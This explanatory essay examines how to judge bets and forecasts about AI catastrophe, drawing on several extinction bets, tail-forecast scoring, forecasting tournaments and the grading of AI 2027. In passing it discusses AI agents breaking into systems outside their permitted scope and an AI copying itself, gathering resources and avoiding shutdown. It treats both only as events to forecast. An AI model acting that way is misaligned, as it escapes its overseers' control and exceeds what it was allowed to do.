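Anna has no reason to accept an ordinary bet on extinction, since she could never collect her winnings. In the usual solution, the optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

Yudkowsky made such a bet with Bryan Caplan, who announced it on Econlib (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then, or if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their own control to end the world. Caplan said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he can't collect if it ends.

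A larger bet began in 2024. Vasco Grilo had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause. He looked for someone very worried about AI and found Greg Colbourn, who thought artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

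Colbourn later accepted the Yudkowsky terms too, with larger sums and a much shorter wait, according to Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

| Bet | Paid first | Repayment before inflation | Survival date | Optimist's yearly return after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | end of 2027 | 21% |
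| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | more than 19% |

#### What the odds reveal about belief

All three pessimists' promises amount to loans that they don't have to repay if the world ends. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan describes his side as mainly a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates will stay below 5.5%. At that rate, he could have doubled his money over the same 13 years without betting.

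To work out what a pessimist's acceptance reveals, we need to know how much she would pay to borrow money even if she were sure of having to repay it. If r is the highest yearly interest rate she would accept, after inflation, and the bet lasts T years, then

break-even probability of catastrophe = 1 − (amount received / amount repaid) × (1 + r)^T.

| Highest interest rate she would accept anyway | Break-even, Caplan–Yudkowsky | Break-even, Grilo–Colbourn |
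|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | 0% | 29% |
| 20% | 0% | 2% |

A person willing to borrow at 6% could take Yudkowsky's side without believing that AI poses any danger. Accepting one of the shorter bets is stronger evidence of the pessimist's beliefs, because the interest is much higher, but only if the pessimist has no urgent use for the money. Colbourn did have an urgent use for it, since he wrote that a sum given to PauseAI now was worth far more than twice as much given in 2028. If so, the terms would have suited him even if he had been certain that everyone would survive. We know his estimate of the chance of not having to repay, about 50%, only from his own statement.

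Commenters on Grilo's post argued that Colbourn had made a bad deal whatever he believed. An ordinary lender also goes unpaid if the world ends, and one commenter estimated that Colbourn could borrow €10,000 and repay about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but the rate might rise above 15%. Even at a constant 15%, he would have owed about €16,700 by January 2028, less than €20,000 plus inflation. But he would have risked losing the cryptocurrency, and he said his main motive was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. Another commenter thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a test of beliefs when the bettor expects to lose money and hopes to gain publicity.

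The optimist's acceptance also reveals little about how likely he thought extinction was. Grilo assumed that he could otherwise earn 5% a year from shares, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the repayment on average. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 30% could have accepted the bet if he trusted Colbourn completely to repay. Grilo's own estimate was one in ten million per year. He expected to realise only 90% of the bet's possible benefits, almost entirely because of ordinary risks such as not being paid.

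It is hard to remove the risk of default without removing the pessimist's reason to bet. Anna gains from early payment only if she can spend the money before the catastrophe. If she must lock up twice that amount as security, she has less to spend than if she had not bet. Colbourn considered using his house as security but heard that a court might not enforce the contract. Escrow would have tied up his funds, and automated cryptocurrency contracts would have required far more security than the bet was worth. He preferred to rely on his reputation but recognised that strangers might not accept it.

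Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. This is weak evidence that they are insincere, because lenders limit how much people can borrow, and someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% also sees a 50% chance of having to live with the debt.

If the world reaches 2028, the evidence will come from the probabilities of catastrophe that the two bettors stated. Colbourn's was about 50% and Grilo's was almost zero, so survival would favour Grilo's forecast by about 2:1.

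### The number of rare outcomes is the sample size

Banks and electricity companies also need to compare forecasts of rare events. The preprint *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows why long records of quiet days can mislead them.

Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast a range that should contain tomorrow's change in a share price 99% of the time. Anna says −3% to 3%, and Ben says −2% to 2%. A standard score for such a forecast, in percentage points, is

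width of the range + 200 × distance by which the result falls outside it.

Lower scores are better, and the 200 is 2 divided by the allowed 1% chance of a miss. On a day when the price stays within 2%, Anna scores 6 and Ben scores 4. They could have calculated this two-point difference the day before, so the day's result adds nothing to it. When the price moves by more than 3%, Ben scores 198 points worse than Anna, which cancels his lead from 99 quiet days.

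Suppose the price moves by more than 3% on 2% of days and otherwise stays within 2%. Anna is then the better forecaster. But there is a 36% chance that 50 days pass without a large move, in which case Ben would be ahead on every one of those days.

Coelho concludes that the sample size is the number of misses, which he calls exceedances, not the number of days. For forecasts at the 97.5% level, a trading year of 250 days contains about six misses. In simulations, he compared an exact range with one that was too narrow or too wide, and counted the misses needed to show which was better. The median count was between 126 and 237 at every level he tried. When misses became 40 times rarer, the comparison needed about 40 times as many days.

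#### A test that favours the less cautious forecaster

Analysts often compare forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average score difference by an estimate of how much luck affects it. If every outcome so far has fallen within both forecasters' ranges, their scores differ by nearly the same amount every day. The estimated effect of luck is then close to zero, so the narrower range appears significantly better.

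Coelho simulated two forecasters who were equally good on average. The Diebold–Mariano test should have wrongly favoured the narrower range only 2.5% of the time. For 99% ranges over 250 days, it did so 12% of the time with bell-curve outcomes and 18.6% of the time when extreme outcomes were more common. It wrongly favoured the wider range at most 2.8% of the time. Coelho also proves that when few misses are likely, any test with properly controlled errors will hardly ever favour the narrower range, so the Diebold–Mariano test's extra verdicts for it are mistakes.

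The same thing happens with real data, but the effect is smaller. Coelho compared six risk models on seven stock indices over 250-day periods. When the test significantly favoured the less cautious model, data from the remaining days contradicted that result 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious one. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. A version of the test that estimates the effect of luck by resampling the data removed most of the bias.

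#### Where the comparison with AI risk holds

Yearly forecasts of an AI catastrophe can produce this error. In a quiet year, Anna's 5% hazard rate earns a Brier score of 0.0025 and Ben's 0.1% earns 0.000001. The difference is the same every quiet year, so a test that estimates noise from how much past differences vary would show Ben as significantly better after two such years. Yet the likelihood ratio after two years is only 1.11 in Ben's favor. The likelihood ratio and the number of catastrophes the pessimist expected are therefore better measures for judging a long series of safe years.

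But a bank can wait for more misses, while extinction would end the series at the first one. Market days also resemble each other more than successive years of AI development do. A safe year with today's systems may provide little evidence about the risk in a year with much stronger ones, even if both forecasters' hazard rates were accurate until then.

Coelho also found a limit on comparing two forecasters who predict the average loss on the very worst days. Without an assumption about how large losses can become, data can show that a forecaster did worse on the days when he was less cautious than the other, but never that he did better. A tiny chance of an enormous loss could reverse the ranking, and even a long record might not contain such a loss. A record of small AI accidents is weak evidence about extinction for the same reason.

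### Counting smaller incidents

Anna and Ben could still bet on smaller incidents, which happen often enough to count. For example, they could bet on how often AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own, break into computer systems outside the ones they are supposed to work in. Suppose Anna expects twice as many break-ins per year as Ben does. If the incidents are independent, luck typically moves the square root of the count by about a half, whatever the rate. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the square roots of the two expected counts must therefore differ by 1.645:

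√(2m) − √m = 1.645, so m = 16.

The bet has to run long enough for Ben to expect about 16 break-ins and Anna to expect 32. They can side with Anna if the count reaches 24. If Ben expects four break-ins a year, the bet takes four years. Larger disagreements can be settled with fewer break-ins. If Anna expects ten times as many as Ben, the bet only has to run long enough for her to expect about six and him to expect fewer than one.

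These numbers are for independent incidents, and break-ins by AI agents may be far from independent. A company might run hundreds of copies of one agent in the same test, and many might attack the same outside network. A judge could count that as one incident, one per agent, or one per computer entered. If every independent cause produced three reports, Anna and Ben would need periods with 48 and 96 expected reports instead of 16 and 32. They should agree to count each common cause once.

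Changes in disclosure and use can distort the count even more. In an invented example, a public register lists 10 break-ins one year and 40 the next.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10 | 40 |
| Separate incidents after merging reports from one faulty test | 10 | 30 |
| Share of incidents that companies disclose | 25% | 50% |
| Estimated true number of incidents | 40 | 60 |
| Amount of agent use, relative to year 1 | 1 | 3 |
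| Incidents per unit of use | 40 | 20 |

The number of reports quadrupled, the number of incidents rose by half, and the rate per unit of use fell by half. If Anna predicted that total damage would grow, the number of incidents is the right comparison. If she predicted that agents would become harder to control, the rate is closer, although it reflects both the agents' behaviour and the quality of the safeguards around them. In practice, nobody knows what share of incidents companies keep secret, so an estimate of the true number might range over a factor of two or more, which would be as large as the disagreement the bet is meant to settle.

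Even a perfect count of break-ins might be only weak evidence about catastrophe. Ben may expect many break-ins and think that people will repair the damage and learn from each one. Suppose an observer gives 30 break-ins in a year a 70% chance if AI eventually causes a catastrophe, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Counting 30 then favours catastrophe by only 1.4:1, though the same count could favour Anna's forecast of incidents by 20:1.

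### The search for earlier tests

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for questions that would resolve soon and still be relevant to existential risk. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

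#### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31.

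The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said the reason was growing attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. With the final medians, reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would favour the sceptics by 0.9988 / 0.80, or 1.25:1, so a bet on the main question would be very weak evidence even after 77 years.

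The participants searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. For 33 candidates, most of which would resolve by 2030, each person estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of a catastrophe after a yes. The researchers then calculated the implied probability of a catastrophe after a no. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

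*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lists both groups' median forecasts. Readers can use these to compare how well a question tests the forecasters with how much its answer would affect their views on catastrophe.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't | Concerned group's catastrophe forecast (yes / no) | Sceptics' catastrophe forecast (yes / no) |
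|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government requires testing of AI models before release | 80% / 10% | 8 for concerned | 4.5 for sceptics | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| METR or similar finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25 for concerned | 1.3 for sceptics | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% / 5% | 6 for concerned | 1.4 for sceptics | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
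| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6.7 for concerned | 1.2 for sceptics | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The question about government testing would make the best bet on the list, with expected evidence of 2.0 bits if the concerned group's probability is right and 1.7 bits if the sceptics' is. But learning the answer would not change the median participant's forecast of catastrophe in either group. A bet on it could show which group understands politics better without bringing them closer to agreement about extinction.

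The question about METR bears more directly on catastrophe. A yes would favour the concerned group as forecasters by 25:1 and raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, though only to 1%. A no, which the sceptics consider 99% likely, would favour them by just 1.3:1. It would also somewhat reassure the concerned group, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

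Some participants would interpret the same disaster in opposite ways. One question in the study described "escalating warning shots," two AI-caused events with large and increasing numbers of deaths. In one version of the question, these events would raise the sceptics' median from 0.10% to 1.3% and lower the concerned group's from 23% to 17%. In another version, they would raise the concerned group's median to 37%. A disaster might show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into controlling it. Anyone who uses incidents as evidence about extinction should state beforehand whether an incident would raise or lower their forecast.

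#### Why the questions closed so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons. The seven years to 2030 are a small part of the period to 2100, and the study may have missed the best questions. Sceptics' low starting forecasts also limit how much they can expect those forecasts to rise. People who start at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance of ever moving above 1% without contradicting themselves, since that alone would make their current forecast higher than 0.1%. Participants may also picture different events when they imagine an AI resisting shutdown, with sceptics thinking of a harmless technicality and concerned participants thinking of an AI defying a government.

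The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone is hard, and that long theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

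Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave nearly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in most economically important fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Even if somebody could settle a bet on those outcomes, the result would give almost no evidence about which group's forecast was better, because the two forecasts are so close.

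#### Conditional trees

The participants gave forecasts for one crux at a time, so the study doesn't show how they would react to several surprises together. The institute's conditional-tree method addresses this by having AI experts forecast along branching sequences of events.

Suppose Anna starts with a 20% chance of catastrophe and Ben with 0.1%. The first branch is whether an AI will show dangerous abilities by 2030, and the next is whether developers will still have no remedy two years later. If both happen, Anna would move to 60% and Ben to 4%. Her odds of catastrophe would then be 36 times his, down from 250 times at the start. If Anna had given this path a 12.5% chance and Ben 1%, the outcome would also favour her as a forecaster by 12.5:1.

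A tree like this can reveal combinations of events that matter much more than any single question. But it requires many more judgements, and most of the branches will never happen, so nobody can check the forecasts for them.

#### Near-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament

The tournament also included short-term questions, which raised the hope that the group with better near-term forecasts would deserve more trust about extinction. A September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress, according to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source. By its account, the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that were later achieved.

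That was a poor forecast, but it doesn't by itself favour the specialists, who had underestimated progress too. The superforecasters gave the result a 9.7% chance, so it could favour the specialists by at most 10:1, even if they had been certain of it. Benchmark results are correlated, so several of them would add less evidence than they seem to. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the two groups in the tournament often agreed about short-term developments while disagreeing about extinction, and accuracy could not distinguish the groups where their forecasts were close.

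A concerned reader can still argue that people who were surprised by the speed of AI progress should be less confident that extinction is centuries away. A sceptic can answer that the specialists were surprised too, and that high benchmark scores don't show that AI will want to kill everyone or be able to. Both arguments depend on how closely skill at forecasting AI progress is related to skill at forecasting extinction.

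The institute expects to know much more about the groups' short-term accuracy in 2030, when most of the collaboration's questions resolve, but leaves open how much that should affect trust in their forecasts for 2100. Suppose the 2030 results favour the concerned group by 20:1, and an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that these results reflect who is right about catastrophe and a 90% chance that they are unrelated to it. For that observer, the results favour the concerned group's view of catastrophe by only about 1.2:1.

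## Judging a settled bet or a record of bets

Someone who reads that Anna has won a bet against Ben can check the result in five steps.

1. Find the probability each of them gave when they made the bet. If they published only the stakes, the break-even probability sets a limit for each side, and the reader can try several figures beyond it.
2. Calculate the likelihood ratio and convert it to bits. If the ratio stays below 20:1 for every plausible pair of probabilities, the bet can't show reliably who forecasts better.
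3. List other start dates, thresholds and measures that both sides would have accepted, and see how often the same side wins. Simon's win over Ehrlich, for example, depended heavily on the decade. If a quarter of the versions go the other way, a rough rule is to treat the result like the ruling of a judge who errs 25% of the time, which limits the ratio to 3:1.
4. Find out how the bet came to public notice. If people are discussing it only because the result was striking, it may be one of many similar bets with duller results.
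5. Compare the winner's reasons with what happened. Suppose Anna bet that AI revenue would triple because AI agents would replace office staff, and it tripled because companies raised their prices. She was right about revenue, but the result gives little support to her view of agents.

The last three steps can only weaken the evidence for the winner, so if the ratio starts at 1.5, there is little reason to investigate further.

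### Alternative terms and mutual consent

A loser can nearly always find some start date or measure that would have made him the winner. In *Truth Serum*, Bryan Caplan argues that a bet carries weight as evidence because both sides agreed to its terms. He thinks it absurd for a loser who accepted a measure beforehand to claim afterwards that he really won. He also points out that anyone can offer terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept them, so refusing a bet doesn't amount to losing it.

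A bet is better evidence when both sides have agreed on how to measure the outcome. They choose the measure before they know whom it will help, so neither can search for a favourable one later. Because they disagree about the subject, a measure that both consider relevant probably is relevant.

When both sides agree to a bet's terms, the loser has to pay, but their agreement doesn't add outcomes or reduce the role of luck. Simon and Ehrlich both agreed to bet on the prices of five metals over ten years, and the result was still weak evidence about slow changes in prices. Barnett agreed to bet on a mathematics benchmark before he had looked at its problems. How much anyone else should learn from a bet's result depends on the size of the likelihood ratio.

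Consent also helps decide which alternative terms are fair to consider. A critic of Simon can reasonably consider a different starting year, since the two men would probably have made the same bet a few years earlier or later. It wouldn't be fair to replace metal prices with AIDS deaths, which Simon refused to bet on.

Caplan also claims that the prospect of a bet improves forecasts before anyone knows the result. He notes that Ehrlich, who was famous for exaggeration, offered Simon fifteen mild predictions in 1995. This benefit would exist even if nobody accepted the bet, though mild predictions also make a bet easier to win.

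### Caplan's winning streak

In an August 2020 Econlib post, Caplan counted 21 wins and no losses in his public bets. He accepted that luck can decide a single bet, but called a consistent record of wins "almost all signal." He asked what would confirm a bettor's superior judgement if an unbroken streak on so many topics didn't. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row by early 2023, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

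The answer depends on how likely he was to win each bet. The table gives the chance that someone with no special insight would do as well, assuming the bets were independent.

| Chance of winning each bet | 21 wins out of 21 | 24 wins out of 24 | At least 24 wins out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.02% | 0.006% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 11% | 8% | 27% |
| 95% | 34% | 29% | 64% |

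The chance of winning each bet matters more than the number of bets. Raising that chance from 80% to 90% makes a streak of 21 wins about twelve times as likely, while extending the streak to 24 at 90% makes it only about a quarter less likely. A bettor who was certain to win every time would be favored over one with a 90% chance on each bet by only 9:1 after 21 wins, and would need 29 wins to pass 20:1.

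#### Beating opponents and beating outsiders

Caplan's 21st win was a bet with his friend Ben Haller that Elizabeth Warren would not become president in 2020. Caplan risked $100 to gain $50, so the odds favored him if Warren's chance was below 33%. An outsider who knew only that several strong candidates would run might have given her 10%.

Suppose Caplan gave Haller a 5% chance of winning. His win then favours his forecast over hers by at least 0.95 / 0.67, or 1.4:1, but over the outsider's by only 0.95 / 0.90, or 1.06:1.

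If all 21 of Caplan's bets had been on the Warren terms, his opponents' forecasts would have implied at most a 0.02% chance that he would win every one. His record would then be very strong evidence that people who bet against him tend to be wrong, but much weaker evidence that he forecasts better than an informed outsider, who might have given the same outcomes a 90% or 95% chance.

One reader of the post commented that Caplan doesn't bet on close questions, because he uses bets to challenge claims he considers very unlikely. Another thought a bettor who wanted the most money would make more bets and accept some losses. Someone who takes even-money bets whenever he is 70% confident should lose three in ten and still make a good profit. Caplan's perfect record suggests that he waited for near-certainties, so it can't show how good his judgement is when he is 70% sure.

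The bets may also be less independent than their variety suggests. Caplan took the less dramatic side in his bets on deaths in France, the end of the world and AI exams. That strategy can win for years and then lose several bets at once in a turbulent period. Caplan wrote that his judgement had not let him foresee the pandemic, the global shutdown or the stock market's recovery.

#### What the count includes

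Caplan announces his bets in public, so he can't quietly drop the ones he loses. Some of his wins are undisputed. In Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, an opponent concedes a 2011 bet on official education statistics, which Caplan had thought would run for another year. But his opponent in a bet on deaths in France never accepted the result, though the count of his wins may not include that bet. His bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn on the end of the world can only add wins to his record, because nobody would be alive to record a loss.

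Few people publish such a long record, which limits the risk that Caplan is just the luckiest of many bettors. The risk would be serious if many did. Among 100 bettors with no insight who each made 21 independent bets with an 80% chance of winning each one, there is a 60% chance that at least one would win every bet.

### The exam bet with Barnett

Caplan's bet with Matthew Barnett may end the streak. ChatGPT had received a D on Caplan's autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. Barnett challenged him to bet on whether AI would keep doing badly, and Caplan (2023) published the terms in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam once. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A− on at least five of them. Otherwise Caplan keeps the $500 Barnett has already paid him.

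Caplan grades the exams himself. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an earlier one. If either man can't comply because of death or incapacity, Caplan's heirs keep the money. That win would have nothing to do with AI, so anyone tracking his record should leave it out.

The even stakes show only that Caplan thought his chance was better than 50%. He also wrote that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. If we take 5% as his probability that AI would succeed, and suppose that Barnett's was 80%, then

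if AI succeeds: 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 for Barnett, or 4 bits

if AI fails: 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 for Caplan, or 2.2 bits.

The first strong evidence came within three months. Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan suspected that the model had seen his blog post about the exam during training, though knowledgeable friends told him it had not. In April 2023 he gave it an exam from a new course that had no earlier exams. GPT-4 got the highest mark in the class, and Caplan accepted in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that its ability was real. The second exam was a good test because a model that had merely memorised his old material would probably have done badly on it.

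Neither exam settles the bet, but in February 2025 a Manifold market put Caplan's chance of winning at 7%. Haller conceded the Warren bet months before the election, so Caplan's record included that win early, but it may not include this probable loss until 2029. A fairer summary of the 2023 count would be 24 wins, no losses and one open bet that he will probably lose. If losing it makes his record 24 wins and one loss, a bettor with no insight but a 90% chance of winning each bet would do at least as well 27% of the time.

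#### The base-rate argument

Losing this bet would not show that Caplan was wrong to start from base rates. If 95% of new technologies disappoint, someone who bets against all of them should expect to lose one bet in twenty. One commenter objected that such a person would be right at least 95% of the time and still miss every transformative technology until it was too obvious to ignore.

Counting wins can miss a difference between forecasters that the log score measures. Suppose 19 of 20 technologies disappoint, and Ben gives each a 5% chance of success, while Anna knows in advance which one will succeed. Ben bets on the right side 19 times and Anna 20 times, so they look almost equally good. But Anna's log score is 5.7 bits higher, and 4.3 of those bits come from the single success.

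Another commenter doubted that exam results mean much, because what AI does in school overlaps little with the skills people need at work. If that is right, a win for Barnett would mainly support his forecasts of AI's test scores.

### Why the winner of a large tournament may not be the best forecaster

A tournament compares hundreds of forecasters, and most people hear only about the winner. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests of 100 yes/no questions to see how often the winner is one of the most accurate entrants. The true probabilities ran from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points, with ten questions at each level. Each contestant had a fixed typical error. For example, if the true probability was 35%, a contestant with an error of 10 points would say 25% or 45%, with equal chance.

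In contests between two people, the more accurate one usually had the better Brier score.

| Difference between the two contestants' errors | Chance that the more accurate one scores better |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 73% to 78% |
| 10 points | 87% to 92% |
| 15 points | 95% to 97% |
| 20 points | 99% |

Aldous then entered 300 contestants in the same tournament, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

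Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50%, so her total score is exactly 25 whatever happens (lower is better). A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random still beats her roughly 15% of the time, when enough of his errors happen to fall on the right side. The best of 100 such contestants would typically score about 23.5.

When only two people compete, the less accurate one has a single chance to get lucky, but a large field has so many less accurate contestants that one of them is almost sure to. Aldous contrasts forecasting with sport, where a mistake nearly always hurts the player. A small error in a forecast probability is almost as likely to help on a given question as to hurt.

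The extreme result depends on some contestants knowing the true probabilities almost exactly. When Aldous raised everyone's errors to between 15 and 45 points, the most accurate contestants became the most likely to win, though winners still came from further down the ranking than one might expect. Nobody knows the true probabilities of AI events very precisely, so a tournament on them is probably closer to this version.

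Aldous also assumed that contestants make independent errors. He considers this a serious limitation of the model, because people who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. In a variant where half the contestants always guessed too high and half always guessed too low, one of the most accurate contestants usually won if events happened about as often as their probabilities implied.

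#### Repeated success

One season can still identify a group of good forecasters, even if it can't identify the best forecaster. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how the Good Judgment Project started with thousands of people, asked more than 100 questions over about nine months, and picked the top 2% as superforecasters. Aldous cites research showing that the superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of later questions. If they had merely been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average.

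Peter Wildeford's first place among 2,975 participants in a 2025 contest is more convincing for the same reason. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026), he regularly finishes in about the top 20. If all entrants were equally good, a given person would reach the top 20 about once in 150 contests. Even if many entrants are casual, several such finishes are better evidence of his skill than the one first place.

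### The AI that won the Metaculus Cup

Jeffrey Liang built the bot that won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. According to Hindustan Times, he spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing power. It finished ahead of bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Liang may have found a better method, or luck may have decided the order among several good bots.

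The Cup has only about fifty questions, half as many as Aldous's simulated tournaments, so luck matters more. But only a small share of the entrants are serious competitors. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd of the 54 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of the serious field. Liang's bot probably had about fifty serious rivals too.

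When fifty serious entrants have similar skill, the most accurate one could have well under a 50% chance of winning. If we know nothing else about the entrants, we should give the winner that same chance of being the most accurate.

Comparing results from successive seasons gives a rough idea of how much skill matters. In July, Astral Codex Ten compared the spring Cup with the summer standings so far. Four of the spring top ten, two humans and two AI systems, were in the top ten again. If luck alone determined the rankings in a field of 54, about two would repeat on average, and four or more would repeat about 7% of the time. This suggests that some entrants are better than others, but it is far from conclusive.

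The result is stronger evidence about bots as a group. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that any bot would win that Cup. A bot's win therefore favours someone who had been certain it would happen over those forecasters by at most 6.7:1. But that person would have predicted only that some bot would win, and any of several strong bots could have won instead of Liang's.

#### Further evidence of its skill

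The simplest further test is the next Cup, which runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 (Metaculus 2026). Observers have now named Liang's bot in advance, so a second high finish would not be subject to the same selection. He would have to enter the same version, or at least record what he changed.

Hindustan Times also reported that the bot was leading a Metaculus competition for AI systems only. This is useful supporting evidence, especially if the competition has as many questions as the spring one, which had 297. The bot's final average score, with an interval around its lead over each named rival, would be more informative than its rank.

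A comparison with stronger humans would also help, since the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In the summer 2026 contest between bots and Metaculus's professional forecasters, Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat all 274 bots, even though the bots' greater number gave them far more chances at a lucky top score.

Other questions would test whether a bot's skill extends beyond the Cup. The Cup's questions resolve within about four months, so they can't show how well a bot forecasts several years ahead. AI systems may also be weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at these.

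Developers can test a bot on old questions by showing it only the information available at the time, which isn't possible with human forecasters. This provides large samples quickly, but if a developer keeps adjusting the bot until it does well on those questions, its score will overstate how well it forecasts. Its score on a few hundred new questions, with no further adjustments, would be better evidence.

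### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies fully automate coding at the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by the end of that year. It is not a bet, but it makes predictions for specific dates, so readers can judge it like one. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

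#### The method and the graders

For each of 15 numerical predictions, the graders estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on pace. These are some of the results.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified | from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
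| Valuation of $500 billion for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| METR's 80% time horizon for coding | authors' central forecast | 104% of the forecast pace |

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions. This is a reason for caution, but they published a spreadsheet with every prediction and result, and their headline figure is less flattering than others they could have chosen. The average over all 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. They rejected both because seven predictions concern computing power, which they consider less important than what AI can do. Instead they averaged within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66%.

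The time-horizon result also depends on which version of the forecast a reader uses. An originally published graph contained an error, and progress ran at 66% of the pace forecast in that graph. Readers in April 2025 saw that faster curve, so a person who had bet against the scenario could reasonably insist on using it.

The graders thought most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but these are harder to check. They acknowledged that one passage, on how companies train their models, was already true when they published it. A prediction like that gives a likelihood ratio of 1, because everyone would have given it the same probability. They also recorded a clear miss, since the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals and they estimated the real lead at zero to two months. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected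 that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

#### How the choice of average changes the verdict

The 15 predictions provide much less evidence than 15 independent ones would. Seven depend on spending on computing, and a company's revenue and valuation usually rise together. If the average correlation between the predictions is 0.3, they provide about as much evidence as three independent predictions, or about two if it is 0.5.

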